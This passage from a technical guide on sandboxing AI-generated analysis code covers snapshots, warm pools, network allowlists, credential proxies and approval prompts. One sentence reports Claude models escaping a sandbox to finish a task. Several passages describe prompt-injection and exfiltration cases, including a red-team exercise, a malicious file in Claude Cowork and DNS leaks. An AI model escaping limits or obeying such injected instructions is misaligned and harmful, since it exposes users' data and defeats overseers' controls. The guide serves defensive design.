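The service could instead prepare a separate image or snapshot for each task, but it would have to know in advance which packages the task needs. Sivaraman and colleagues found that in 31% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first round of code. Agents decide what to do next after seeing the previous result, so neither the user nor the developer can reliably predict the full list. Storing the snapshots is also a problem, since the scripts in the team's tests would have needed 1,308 of them, which take up 279 gigabytes.

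Readie uses a few dozen small snapshots, each of which suits many scripts. It prepares them in advance:

1. It measures how long each package takes to import and how much memory it uses. It loads the packages that this one depends on first, so that it doesn't count anything twice.
2. It lists the packages imported by each of 15,299 scripts, which the team collected from public sources or generated with language models. Each distinct set of packages is a candidate for a snapshot.
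3. It chooses the candidate that would most reduce the total startup time of all the scripts, then the one that would reduce it most given the first choice, and so on. It stops when no remaining candidate fits in the storage or reduces the total.

This procedure doesn't guarantee the best possible set. A more thorough method, which also tried swapping snapshots in and out, reduced the total by at most another 7% on the same scripts and took about twice as long to run.

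When a new script arrives, Readie lists its imports and estimates the startup time from each snapshot:

```
T(r, c) = t_base + α × (sum of m_p for every p in D_c)
                 + (sum of t_p for every p in D_r that is not in D_c)
```

- *r* is the set of packages that the script imports, and *c* is the set that the snapshot was built from.
- *D_r* and *D_c* are the same sets with all the packages they depend on added.
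- *p* is a single package, *m_p* is the memory it uses in megabytes, and *t_p* is the time it takes to import from disk in seconds.
- *t_base* is the fixed time needed to create any sandbox.
- *α* is the extra time needed to restore each megabyte of a snapshot.
- *T(r, c)* is the estimated startup time in seconds.

The team timed restores of 50 snapshots and fitted a straight line to the results, which gave 0.32 seconds for *t_base* and 0.0031 seconds per megabyte for *α*.

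One of the team's examples is a 32-megabyte snapshot containing pandas, NumPy, the chart library Matplotlib and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Restoring it should take 0.32 + 0.0031 × 32, or about 0.42 seconds. Suppose the service also has a 400-megabyte snapshot that adds PyTorch and XGBoost, a forecasting library. This should take 0.32 + 0.0031 × 400, or 1.56 seconds. Sivaraman and colleagues give import times of 0.7 seconds for XGBoost and 14.8 seconds for PyTorch, so the estimates for three scripts are:

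| Script | 32 MB snapshot | 400 MB snapshot | Readie's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales by region (pandas) | 0.42 s | 1.56 s | 32 MB |
| Sales forecast (pandas, XGBoost) | 0.42 + 0.7 = 1.12 s | 1.56 s | 32 MB |
| Neural-network forecast (pandas, PyTorch) | 0.42 + 14.8 = 15.22 s | 1.56 s | 400 MB |

The smaller snapshot is better for the second script even though it lacks XGBoost. The formula also helps decide whether to add a package to a snapshot. If XGBoost used 50 megabytes, adding it would delay every script that used the snapshot by 0.155 seconds and save 0.7 seconds for those that needed it. The average wait would fall only if more than 22% of the scripts needed XGBoost.

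Readie copies the chosen snapshot into a new gVisor container, imports any missing packages, runs the script and destroys the container. Some packages change how other packages behave as soon as they are imported. If a snapshot contains one of these, a script could give a different result because of a package it doesn't import, so the developer should leave such packages out of the snapshots.

### How much time Readie saves

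Sivaraman and colleagues compared Readie with three other methods on 1,535 scripts that they had not used to choose the snapshots. Each method could use up to 15 gigabytes of storage, and Readie fitted 33 snapshots into this. These averages come from dividing the team's total times by the number of scripts:

| Method | Average startup, including imports | Average whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages for each script | 17.1 s | 23.1 s |
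| One large image | 4.9 s | 11.1 s |
| A snapshot for each set of packages | 2.3 s | 9.1 s |
| Readie | 0.8 s | 6.9 s |

Startup was 3 to 22 times faster with Readie, but the whole run was only 1.3 to 3.3 times faster because running the script itself still took about six seconds on average. The separate snapshots were slower mainly because most did not fit in the server's storage, so the service had to fetch them from elsewhere. When the team removed the storage limit, the two methods started equally quickly, but the separate snapshots took up 279 gigabytes, compared with 20 for Readie's setup.

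The test scripts came from the same kinds of sources as the scripts used for planning, which favours Readie. The team therefore had a different agent write another 832 scripts without seeing the originals. Average startup rose to 1.9 seconds, and one script in 20 took more than seven seconds. Readie was still at least twice as fast as the other methods.

The team also recorded an agent's work on three sets of data-analysis tasks and reran its code in Readie and in the sandbox supplied with each set. The set most like the sales manager's question had short questions about a CSV file, and its code finished 13 times faster in Readie. On the other two sets, where the code ran for longer, it finished only 1.2 times faster.

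A service like the sales tool, which offers a fixed list of packages, may not need Readie's selection method. When the team grouped thousands of scripts by the packages they used, one snapshot built around NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn was the best match for 83% of the scripts in the three largest groups. For such a service, one snapshot with pandas and a chart library would probably provide most of the benefit.

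### Cold starts on four kinds of infrastructure

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways to run an agent's code: a commercial hosted sandbox, a single container, containers managed by Kubernetes (software that distributes containers across a cluster of servers) and full virtual machines rented from a cloud provider. They repeated each test 100 times with similar software, resource limits and locations, and turned off special optimisations such as fetching images in advance.

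The hosted sandbox ran a minimal command fastest, followed by the single container, Kubernetes and the virtual machine. The virtual machine's median cold start was about 110 times as long as the hosted sandbox's. On a heavier task, which involved downloading a software project, applying a change and running its tests, the virtual machine took only 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox.

The relative difference between fast-starting and slow-starting sandboxes shrinks as commands run longer, because the extra startup time stays roughly the same. If one sandbox starts in 0.2 seconds and another in 20, the second takes 100 times as long to run an instant command. If the command takes 20 seconds, the totals are 20.2 and 40 seconds, so the second takes about twice as long.

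In sessions of 150 actions, the fastest option took 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5, not counting the model's processing time. The sales tool runs only a few short scripts per question, so its results would be closer to those for the minimal command. For a nightly report that takes ten minutes, the choice of infrastructure would make little difference to the total time.

All the researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the category that came first in their comparison. They say the absolute times are specific to their setup and the differences between the options are more informative. On light tasks, the hosted sandbox's startup times also varied more than the others', so some users would wait noticeably longer than the median. The comparison measured speed but not isolation, and the earlier inspection of Daytona's container settings showed that a fast hosted sandbox can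 have a weaker boundary than a microVM.

### Warm pools

A service can also keep a warm pool of sandboxes that are already running, assign one to each request and start a replacement in the background. A pool can also be reserved server capacity, as with the placeholder pods that Pigment uses.

Several cloud providers sell warm pools. Google's runs on Kubernetes and supports gVisor. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that it can hand out 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. It can refill the pool from suspended virtual machines, which cost less to keep than running ones. Microsoft's gives each sandbox its own virtual machine. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps custom container sessions*, the developer sets how many sandboxes to keep ready, and the service destroys each one after its user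 has been inactive for a while. Microsoft's ready-made Python sandboxes come with pandas and Matplotlib installed (Jan-Kalis, 2026, *Even simpler to Safely Execute AI-generated Code*).

The right pool size depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one occupies a sandbox. AWS's *Configuring provisioned concurrency for a function* gives this formula:

```
sandboxes in use = average requests per second × average duration in seconds
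```

AWS suggests adding 10% to the number of sandboxes typically in use at the busiest times. Suppose the sales tool receives 1,800 questions in its busiest hour, or 0.5 per second, and each question occupies a sandbox for ten seconds, including pauses while the model writes the next script. On average, 0.5 × 10 = 5 sandboxes are in use. Adding 10% gives 5.5, so the service needs six.

Keeping a sandbox open for a whole conversation requires many more sandboxes. If customers ask five questions per conversation, a new conversation starts every ten seconds, or 0.1 per second. If each sandbox stays open for 15 minutes, 0.1 × 900 = 90 are open at once, and the service needs 99. Most sit idle while the customer reads an answer or goes to a meeting. Suspending these sandboxes frees most of their memory and keeps the customer's variables, but adds a short delay when the next question arrives.

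AWS's formula assumes that the service reuses sandboxes. If it destroys each one after a single question, it also needs spares to cover the time it takes to start replacements. At 0.5 questions per second and with a four-second cold start, two questions arrive on average before a replacement is ready. Two spares would often run out, because questions don't arrive at regular intervals. If customers ask questions independently, a pool that aims to keep five spares will be empty for about one question in 20, and one that aims to keep seven will be empty for fewer than one in 200.

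Many customers may open the tool at the same time, such as nine on a Monday morning. AWS can enlarge a pool automatically, but only after the higher load has lasted at least three minutes. The developer can schedule the increase in advance for predictable peaks. If the pool still runs out, AWS starts more sandboxes on demand. The customer then waits longer, but the isolation is no weaker, so this fallback is safer than the one in CrewAI's tool. The main disadvantage of a large pool is cost, since AWS charges for prepared capacity even if nobody uses it.

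### Starting the sandbox before the script is finished

SpecBox, built by Zhang and colleagues, needs fewer idle sandboxes because it predicts which ones an agent will use. As the model writes its response, SpecBox looks for words associated with each tool and compares the meaning of the text with the tools' descriptions. It also learns from earlier sessions which tool tends to follow which. It then starts the likely sandbox while the model is still writing, and discards it if the prediction is wrong.

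The team varied the number of matching words needed to start a sandbox. With one word, SpecBox started the wrong sandbox in 20 of 100 runs. With three words, it made three mistakes but often started the sandbox too late to save much time. Two words gave the shortest average wait, 0.32 seconds, with five mistakes.

At the heaviest load tested, 99% of sessions finished within 88.7 seconds using SpecBox, compared with 257.2 seconds when sandboxes started only on request. Memory use peaked at 49.4 gibibytes with SpecBox, 80.6 gibibytes when every sandbox was kept ready, and 40.4 gibibytes when sandboxes started on request. Some of the time saved comes from reusing earlier results and transferring large files more efficiently, rather than from prediction.

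An analysis tool can start a sandbox as soon as a question arrives, without these predictions, because almost every question leads to a Python script. If the model takes three seconds to write the script, a two-second cold start adds no waiting time and a four-second one adds one second.

### Speedups that keep isolation and speedups that weaken it

Whether a faster start weakens isolation depends on what one customer's code can leave behind for another's.

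| Method | What customers share | Isolation between customers |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of a clean snapshot for each run | The same initial memory and files | Kept, if the snapshot contains no secrets or customer data |
| A warm pool of unused sandboxes, each destroyed after use | The same image | Kept |
| One sandbox for each customer's conversation | The same image | Kept |
| Passing a used sandbox to the next customer | Leftover files, variables and running programs | Lost |
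| Running several customers' scripts from shared live memory | Data and packages in that memory | Weakened |
| Reusing earlier results | Past answers | Kept only if each customer has a separate store |

Passing a used sandbox from one customer to another can expose their data and saves very little time, since restoring a new sandbox from a small snapshot takes less than half a second. The first customer's `sales.csv` may still be on the disk, where the second customer's script can read it. A malicious script could also replace the function that opens CSV files with one that saves a copy of everything it reads. Cleaning the sandbox between customers would mean finding every change that hostile code might have made, so destroying it is more reliable.

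Developers can easily miss this risk in AWS's original Lambda service, which runs their functions on request. A function's environment normally stays available for later requests, whichever customer they come from. AWS's *Tenant isolation* warns that data from earlier requests might therefore be accessible. In November 2025, AWS added a mode that gives each customer separate environments (AWS, 2025). This mode causes more cold starts, and developers can't combine it with prepared capacity or with SnapStart, Lambda's snapshot feature. To separate customers and still use such a speedup, they have to move to Lambda MicroVMs, which gives each session its own copy of a snapshot.

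Even with the new mode, every customer's requests run with the same permissions. If those permissions allow access to storage that holds everyone's uploads, a script could read another customer's file without leaving its own environment.

Some research systems save time by letting requests share live memory, for instance by starting each new process as a copy of a running one. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that this sharing can weaken isolation. Readie avoids the problem by restoring a saved snapshot into a separate container for each script.

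Copies of a snapshot can still cause problems because they start out identical. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) identifies two: the saved memory may contain secrets, and the copies may fail to generate unique values. Python's `random` module, for example, chooses its starting point when a program imports it. If the import happened before the snapshot, every copy will produce the same sequence of random numbers. A tool that used these numbers to name private download links could give two customers the same link, or let one guess the other's.

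To prevent this, AWS's *Working with snapshots* recommends creating identifiers, secrets and random values after each copy starts, and taking randomness from the operating system. The developer should also take the snapshot before any customer data or passwords enter the sandbox.

Reusing earlier results needs similar care. SpecBox can return a stored result when a new request to the same tool is similar enough to an old one, but only for tools that always give the same output for the same input. Two sales scripts that differ only in "Q3" and "Q4" have almost identical text but produce different results. An analysis tool should therefore reuse a result only when the script and the data match exactly, and only for the customer who first received it.

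## Giving code the data, packages and network it needs

The coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey had more trouble with files, network connections and missing tools than with slow sandboxes. An analysis tool has similar problems when a script can't open a table, import a library or look up a figure online. A developer can usually give the script only the file, library or connection it lacks. Running the script on the host or giving it unrestricted internet access would solve all of these problems at once, but the sandbox would then protect very little.

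### Data

An application can copy data into the sandbox before the script runs, let the script fetch the data itself, or use a broker. A broker is a program outside the sandbox that accepts a limited set of requests from the script and fetches the data for it.

| Method | What the sandbox needs | What a hostile script could read |
|---|---|---|
| Copying data in | The chosen files | Those files |
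| Letting the script fetch it | A login and a network connection | Everything the login can open |
| Using a broker | A connection to the broker | Whatever the broker is willing to return |

Copying data into the sandbox is the easiest method to secure because the sandbox then needs neither a password nor a network. QDash, a tool for analysing calibration data from quantum chips, works this way. According to QDash's *Sandboxed Python Execution*, it stores the results of earlier lookups and gives them to the script under short names, so the model can write `data["t1"]` instead of copying thousands of readings into its reply. However, QDash runs the script inside its own main process, so developers should adopt its way of moving data but not its isolation.

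Hosted tools limit how much data a user can copy in. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists a limit of 30 megabytes per file, and Google's *Code Execution* lists 100 megabytes per request for a sandbox service on Google Cloud. The application also has to decide what to copy before it has the script. If it reads the sales table through a shared database account, it should remove any rows and columns that the user isn't allowed to see, because the script can read everything it receives.

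A script that fetches its own data can retrieve exactly what it needs, even from a very large database. But it then holds a login, and a hostile script can use that login for anything it permits. This method is reasonable for public data, or when each user has a separate read-only login limited to their own records.

A broker works better for private data that is too large or varied to copy in advance. Cloudflare's *Connect to Workers bindings* describes a script that requests a file from an internal hostname. A program outside the sandbox receives the request, adds the sandbox's identifier to the start of the file path, and reads the file from storage. The script doesn't supply the identifier, so it can't request another sandbox's files. For its lighter sandboxes, which run JavaScript, Cloudflare recommends blocking internet access entirely and giving the code only specific resources of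 this kind.

A broker for the sales database might offer one function, `revenue(year, quarter)`, and take the customer's identity from the login session. If customers started asking about returns or discounts, the developer would have to write another function. Every function also adds code that hostile scripts could exploit, so a small broker is easier to secure than one that accepts any database query.

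### Packages

A fixed set of preinstalled packages is enough for many analysis tools. Google's *Code execution* lists 37 libraries for the Gemini API, which gives developers access to Google's Gemini models. The libraries include pandas, Matplotlib and scikit-learn, and developers can't add their own. Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel* describes a similar approach, in which Anaconda, a distributor of Python software, chooses the libraries. Scripts can use preinstalled packages without a network connection, and the developer can test every package before customers use it.

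If customers need a wider choice of packages, the developer can provide a mirror, a copy of a public package collection on a server the developer controls. The mirror can hold only approved packages, or pass on requests to the public collection, as ChatGPT's appears to do. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's sandbox could install Python and JavaScript packages even though it couldn't make outgoing network requests. OpenAI had set the installation programs to use an internal server.

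Allowing the public package sites themselves is riskier because people can upload to them as well as download. The package option in Claude includes GitHub, a site where anyone can publish code. Anthropic says in the network requirements for Claude Science, its product for scientific work, that GitHub access also covers `git push`, the command for uploading. Adding a private mirror for Python packages doesn't prevent these uploads, because Claude Science then removes the public Python sites from its allowlist but keeps GitHub and the JavaScript package collection. Developers who want a mirror to be the only source should check what else remains on the list.

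When a script imports a package that is missing, the application can:

1. tell the model which packages are available, so that it can rewrite the script
2. install the package from the mirror, if the developer has approved it
3. record the request, so that the developer can consider adding the package to the image.

Rewriting the code to use an available package often works because packages overlap in what they do. For example, XGBoost isn't on the Gemini API's list, but scikit-learn offers a similar forecasting method. The new forecast may differ slightly, so the answer should name the method used. Automatically installing any package the model names is dangerous because models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish malicious code under an unused name.

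An analysis tool should also install packages and cut off the sandbox's web access before it copies in `sales.csv`. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) shows a sandbox that can contact two approved sites while it installs packages and then loses web access. With this order, a malicious package could still run when the script imports it, but it would have no customer data during installation and no web access afterwards.

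### Network access

Blocking all outbound network traffic is the best default for a tool that analyses uploaded files. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, describes controls on outbound traffic as mandatory for coding agents because they stop a hijacked agent from sending data to an arbitrary site or giving an attacker remote control.

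An exercise at Anthropic shows why developers shouldn't rely on the model to refuse instead. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect it. According to Anthropic, only limits on file access and egress would have protected the credentials.

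If scripts need some network access, an allowlist can restrict them to named sites, but a small mistake can make it useless. Several sample allowlists in Google's *Environments in managed agents* name GitHub and also contain the entry `*`, which permits every other site. Google explains what the entry does, but a developer who copies one of these samples to connect to GitHub will also open the sandbox to the whole internet.

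A correct allowlist can still leak data through a site it permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and needs to contact Anthropic's service. An outside party reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The allowlist let the request through because it was going to an approved address.

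Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it permits everything a script can do at that address. The company added a proxy, a program that passes on network requests and can inspect them first. The proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic also noted that the virtual machine software had been dependable and that its own allowlist proxy had failed.

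A proxy can restrict what a script does at a permitted site. Wang and Zheng consider an allowlist of network addresses insufficient, for the same reason Anthropic gives. Their Sandlock can also limit requests by method, which distinguishes reading from sending, and by path, which identifies a particular page or function. Permitting only reads helps, but a script can still leak a sales figure by putting it in the address of a page it requests. ChatGPT has a separate tool for downloading files, which would not open an address containing text Willison had added because that address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. Willison thought this restriction was probably safe but had not tested it against a determined attacker.

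Other kinds of traffic may bypass the proxy. *Handle outbound traffic* explains that Cloudflare's proxy handles only web requests, so the developer must also set `enableInternet` to false to block other traffic. The setting is on by default. A script can also leak data through the domain name system (DNS), which finds the network address for a site's name, by hiding the data in the name it looks up. NVIDIA recommends allowing only trusted DNS servers. Even a trusted server may pass the name on to one run by the attacker, so it is safer if the server answers only for names on the allowlist.

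Separating network access from private data can also prevent leaks. Sandlock can run a task in stages with different permissions. One stage downloads public information without access to the sales table, and the next reads the table without network access. Data passes only from the first stage to the second. Wang and Zheng propose this arrangement because prompt injection is most dangerous when one program can read both private data and untrusted text and can also contact the outside world.

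### How hosted tools set network and package access

This table shows how settings differed among the main hosted analysis tools in 2026. The entry for ChatGPT's packages comes from Willison's tests, and the others come from the providers' documentation, including OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*.

| Tool | Date | Network access for the code | Packages | Ways to supply outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
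| ChatGPT | August (packages: January) | No web requests | Preinstalled, with more from an internal server | Uploads and connected sources |
| Claude: Free, Pro and Max | May | On, for approved package sources | Preinstalled, with more from those sources | Uploads and connected services |
| Claude: Team | May | Documentation conflicts: either off or package sources only | Depends on the network setting | Uploads and connected services |
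| Claude: Enterprise | May | Off for new organisations | Preinstalled unless an owner allows more | Uploads and connected services |
| Gemini API | September | No network setting documented | 37 fixed libraries | Files sent with the request; Google Search |
| Google Cloud Code Execution | 2026 | None | Fixed set | Files sent with the request |
| Python in Excel | September | None | Fixed set from Anaconda | Cells and data connections in the workbook |

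None of these tools gives scripts unrestricted internet access by default. Owners of Claude Team and Enterprise accounts can allow access to package sources, particular sites or nearly everything, and Anthropic describes the last option as the riskiest. It recommends starting with network access off, then adding package sources, then particular sites, as the organisation becomes more confident.

Anthropic writes on the same page that turning off Claude's network setting eliminates the risk of data leaving the sandbox, but that communication through connected services remains possible. A company that has connected Claude to its email or document storage needs to review those permissions separately.

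Products from one provider can also have opposite network defaults. Google offers managed agents, which run in a sandbox and can analyze data, through two services. According to Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents*, agents in the Gemini API have unrestricted outgoing access unless the developer adds an allowlist. According to Google's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, agents on Google Cloud have no network access until the developer adds an allowlist. A developer who moves a tool from Google Cloud to the Gemini API would therefore need to add an allowlist to keep network access restricted.

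### Using a key without giving it to the script

Many useful services require a key, and a script can read any key stored in the sandbox's environment variables. A short-lived key limits how long a thief can use it, but the script still has it until it expires. Cloudflare also says that many services don't support short-lived keys directly.

A proxy outside the sandbox can add the key after the request has left. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) introduced this feature in April. It has to work with HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which normally prevents anything between the script and the service from reading or changing a request. The process is as follows:

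1. The developer stores the key with the proxy and writes a short function, called a handler, for the service's hostname.
2. When the sandbox starts, Cloudflare creates a certificate authority for that sandbox alone. A certificate authority vouches for the identity of websites. The sandbox receives the public certificate and trusts it, but the private key stays outside.
3. The script sends an ordinary HTTPS request to the service without a key.
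4. Cloudflare's software intercepts the request. It presents a certificate for the service's hostname, issued by the sandbox's own authority, so the script accepts the connection and the software can decrypt the request.
5. The proxy checks the hostname against the list of forbidden sites and then the allowlist, if the developer has set one.
6. The handler copies the request, adds the key to its headers (the part that carries information about the request), and sends it to the real service over a new connection.
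7. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply back to the script.

The script gets its data without ever holding the key. If the developer replaces the key, the next request uses the new one without changing the sandbox. The handler can also look up a different key for each sandbox, so one customer's script can't use another customer's account. The proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, and Cloudflare says the added delay is extremely small but gives no measurement. Vercel and Google offer the same basic design.

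A script can misuse a key it can't see, because the handler adds the key to any request for that hostname. If the key permits deletion, the script could delete records. Developers should use a key with the fewest possible permissions and have the handler refuse requests the tool doesn't need. They should also check that the service never repeats the request's headers in its replies, since that would reveal the key to the script.

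Some software needs extra work to run with this design. Cloudflare tries to make common programs trust the new certificate, but a package with its own list of trusted authorities may reject it. Most databases don't use web requests, so the proxy can't add a password to a direct connection. A broker works better there because it can log in to the database from outside the sandbox.

### Keeping work between questions

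If the application keeps one sandbox open so that the sales manager's later questions can use earlier variables, the developer has to decide how long to keep it open. Python in Excel keeps its container until the user closes the workbook or a time limit expires, then destroys it. Google Cloud's sandboxes can keep their memory for up to 14 days, and developers can change this limit.

Keeping a customer's sandbox between sessions also keeps anything an attacker has left in it. A script that plants a malicious file on Monday could then affect an analysis on Thursday. For most questions, the application can save the table and the finished charts outside the sandbox and recreate everything else. This also protects the customer's work if the sandbox stops unexpectedly. In Cloudflare's *Sandbox*, files disappear when the container stops unless the developer has saved a snapshot.

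Stored work has to belong to one customer's session. In Cloudflare's design, everyone who talks to the same instance of an agent shares its sandbox, so the developer has to create a separate instance for each user. A single instance for all customers would mix their files.

### Changes the user can undo

A script sometimes needs to change the user's files. An analyst using a notebook might want to replace "north" with "North" in every table in the project folder. A script with write access to that folder can make the change, but it can also damage the tables.

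Sandlock can put a write layer over the folder. When the script changes a file, Sandlock saves the change separately and leaves the original alone. If the script reads the file again, it gets the changed version, so it runs normally. Wang and Zheng describe three options for the changes once the script finishes: apply them, discard them, or keep them separate for inspection. A dry run shows what would change without applying anything. If the preview listed one deleted table among 12 edited ones, the analyst would know to discard the result.

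Claude Cowork has simpler controls. The user can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with permission to write but not delete. The last setting would stop a script from deleting a table but probably not from emptying it, as an agent did to a file in *VeriHarm-Bench*. A write layer protects against both deleting and emptying.

Tools that work on uploaded copies, such as Claude's web version, don't need a write layer to protect the original. The script edits the copy, and the user downloads the result if they want it. Neither method can take back data the script has already sent.

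### Error messages that help the model

When the sandbox blocks a script, the model usually tries again, up to five times in the Gemini API. Retrying helps only if the model can identify what went wrong. An error like "Forbidden" could mean that the sandbox blocked the request or that the website rejected it, so the model may waste several attempts on other websites.

A good refusal message includes the limit and a permitted alternative. When ChatGPT's download tool rejected Willison's address, the error message included an instruction for the model to open the address with the web-browsing tool first. Developers can often prevent such failures by describing the limits to the model in advance. In Cloudflare's example, the model learns from the description of the command-running tool that the sandbox has no internet access.

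The refusal's wording also affects whether the final answer is correct. If a script can't fetch an exchange rate, the model may hard-code a rate from its training data. The new script will run, but its result may be wrong. In *TrustDABench*, Shi and colleagues found that models similarly tended to calculate answers from data that couldn't support them. The refusal should therefore include an instruction to report missing data rather than guess.

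Models can also respond to a limit by trying to get around it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. A clear alternative gives the model an easier way to finish, but the isolation boundary still has to hold if the model ignores that alternative. Explaining the limits to the model may also reveal them to an attacker, but this does little harm if the sandbox enforces them, because the attacker could discover them by trial and error.

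### A script that needs a currency rate

Suppose the sales manager asks which region lost the most revenue and wants the loss in euros at today's rate, but the table is in dollars. The model writes a script that requests the rate from a currency website, and the sandbox blocks the request.

The quickest fix is to turn on internet access, but a hostile script could then send `sales.csv` anywhere. Adding the currency website to an allowlist is safer, although a script could still include sales figures in its requests to that site. The script needs only one number, so the developer writes a broker that can return nothing else. In Cloudflare's system, with `enableInternet` set to false, the handler could look like this:

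```javascript
MySandbox.outboundByHost = {
  "rates.internal": async (request, env) => {
    const currency = new URL(request.url).pathname.slice(1);    // such as "EUR"
    if (!["EUR", "GBP", "JPY"].includes(currency)) {
      return new Response("Available: EUR, GBP, JPY", { status: 403 });
    }
    const reply = await fetch(env.RATES_ADDRESS + currency, {
      headers: { "x-auth-token": env.RATES_KEY },               // stays outside the sandbox
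    });
    const { rate, date } = await reply.json();
    return Response.json({ rate, date });                       // only these two values go back
  },
};
```

The handler reads only the currency code from the script's request. It then writes its own request to the currency service, in which the script controls only the choice among three currencies. A limit on the number of requests would stop a script from using up the company's allowance with the service.

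The developer also adds a small Python module called `rates` to the sandbox image, with a function that contacts the handler. The refusal for any other website now reads:

```text
This sandbox has no internet access.
For exchange rates from US dollars, use: from rates import usd_to
If the data you need is not available, say so. Do not use a remembered value.
```

The model rewrites the script:

```python
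import pandas as pd
from rates import usd_to
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
totals = sales.pivot_table(index="region", columns="quarter",
                           values="revenue", aggfunc="sum")
change = (totals["Q4"] - totals["Q3"]) * usd_to("EUR")
print(change.sort_values().head(1))
```

If the West region lost $120,000 and the rate is 0.90, the script prints a loss of €108,000. Converting to euros doesn't change which region the script reports, because it multiplies every figure by the same rate. The application can show the date of the rate beside the answer, so the manager can check that the rate is current.

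The blocked attempt makes the manager wait for one extra response from the model, which takes about 0.5 to 3 seconds at the speeds Maiti reports. The developer can avoid this delay by mentioning `usd_to` in the instructions the model receives before it writes the first script. If many customers ask for conversions, the application could instead download a table of rates each morning and copy it into every sandbox along with the sales data, so the script would need no network connection.

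## Replacing approval prompts with limits and safe defaults

The developer had decided in advance that scripts could request exchange rates for three currencies and nothing else, so the sandbox could let the script fetch the rate without the sales manager's approval. Many coding agents, by contrast, could at first do almost anything, but the user had to approve each action.

### Why approving each action works badly

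Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because most users were developers who could read the commands. Within weeks, however, the company saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve many actions. Users approved about 93% of the prompts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

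A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic tested attention more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, described in ITmedia's Japanese news report *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. The testers did coding tasks without knowing what the experiment measured. Partway through, one permission prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it.

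Early in a session, testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, they refused it about 5% of the time. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but the refusal rate was low even at the start. The testers worked in a specially prepared environment, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own files.

People may do worse when they supervise several agents at once. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, which describes the sandbox in the code editor Cursor, Haugland (2026) reports that fatigue gets worse when engineers have to switch between prompts from different agents.

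Even an attentive user sees only the command, which may reveal little about what it will do. A prompt to run `python analysis.py` doesn't show whether the script adds up sales or copies a password. Rules that approve or refuse commands by their text are no better than other text filters. The developers of Zed, another code editor, warn that such rules in their editor won't stop an attacker.

Anthropic has since handed much of the reviewing to a separate model, in a feature called auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the feature would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. It missed 7% of a set of simulated attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic describes auto mode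 as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

### Asking only at the boundary

With a sandbox, the agent needs approval only for actions outside the limits. It can edit project files and run tests without asking, because the operating system stops those commands from reaching anything else. If a command tries to contact a new website, the sandbox blocks it and notifies the user. According to Claude Code's *Sandboxing* page, the user can then refuse the request, allow it once, or allow it permanently.

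Replacing approval prompts with limits and safe defaults can improve both security and convenience. The user answers fewer questions, and the limits still apply to a harmful command run within the sandbox, even if the user approved it or never saw it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that in Codex, the sandbox determines what a command can do, while a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

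Anthropic and Cursor have both published figures on how much this reduces interruptions. Anthropic's comes from Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025).

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 93% of prompts approved (Anthropic) | Users' answers to permission prompts in Claude Code | How many commands were dangerous, and whether users read them |
| 84% fewer prompts with sandboxing (Anthropic) | Permission prompts during the company's internal use | How many people and tasks it covers, and whether other users see the same drop |
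| 40% fewer stops with sandboxing (Cursor) | How often sandboxed agents stopped, compared with unsandboxed ones | Why they stopped, and whether both groups did similar work |

Anthropic's 84% is based on prompts and Cursor's 40% on stops, and the figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better than Cursor's.

These figures also measure interruptions, not attacks prevented. A tool that automatically approved every action would eliminate prompts without making anyone safer. The security benefit depends on what the limits block, so it needs separate tests.

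Fewer prompts may help people pay attention to those that remain. With an 84% reduction, a user answers eight prompts instead of 50. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so the limits have to provide most of the protection.

### The reasons behind Codex's defaults

A sandbox reduces interruptions only if its limits allow ordinary work. OpenAI's November 2026 article *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains how the company tried to set such limits. The workspace is the folder where the agent is working.

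| Action | Default | Reason | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing files | Allowed in the workspace, except in certain folders such as `.git` and `.codex` | The agent can edit code without asking each time | A changed file can do harm later if a program outside the sandbox runs it |
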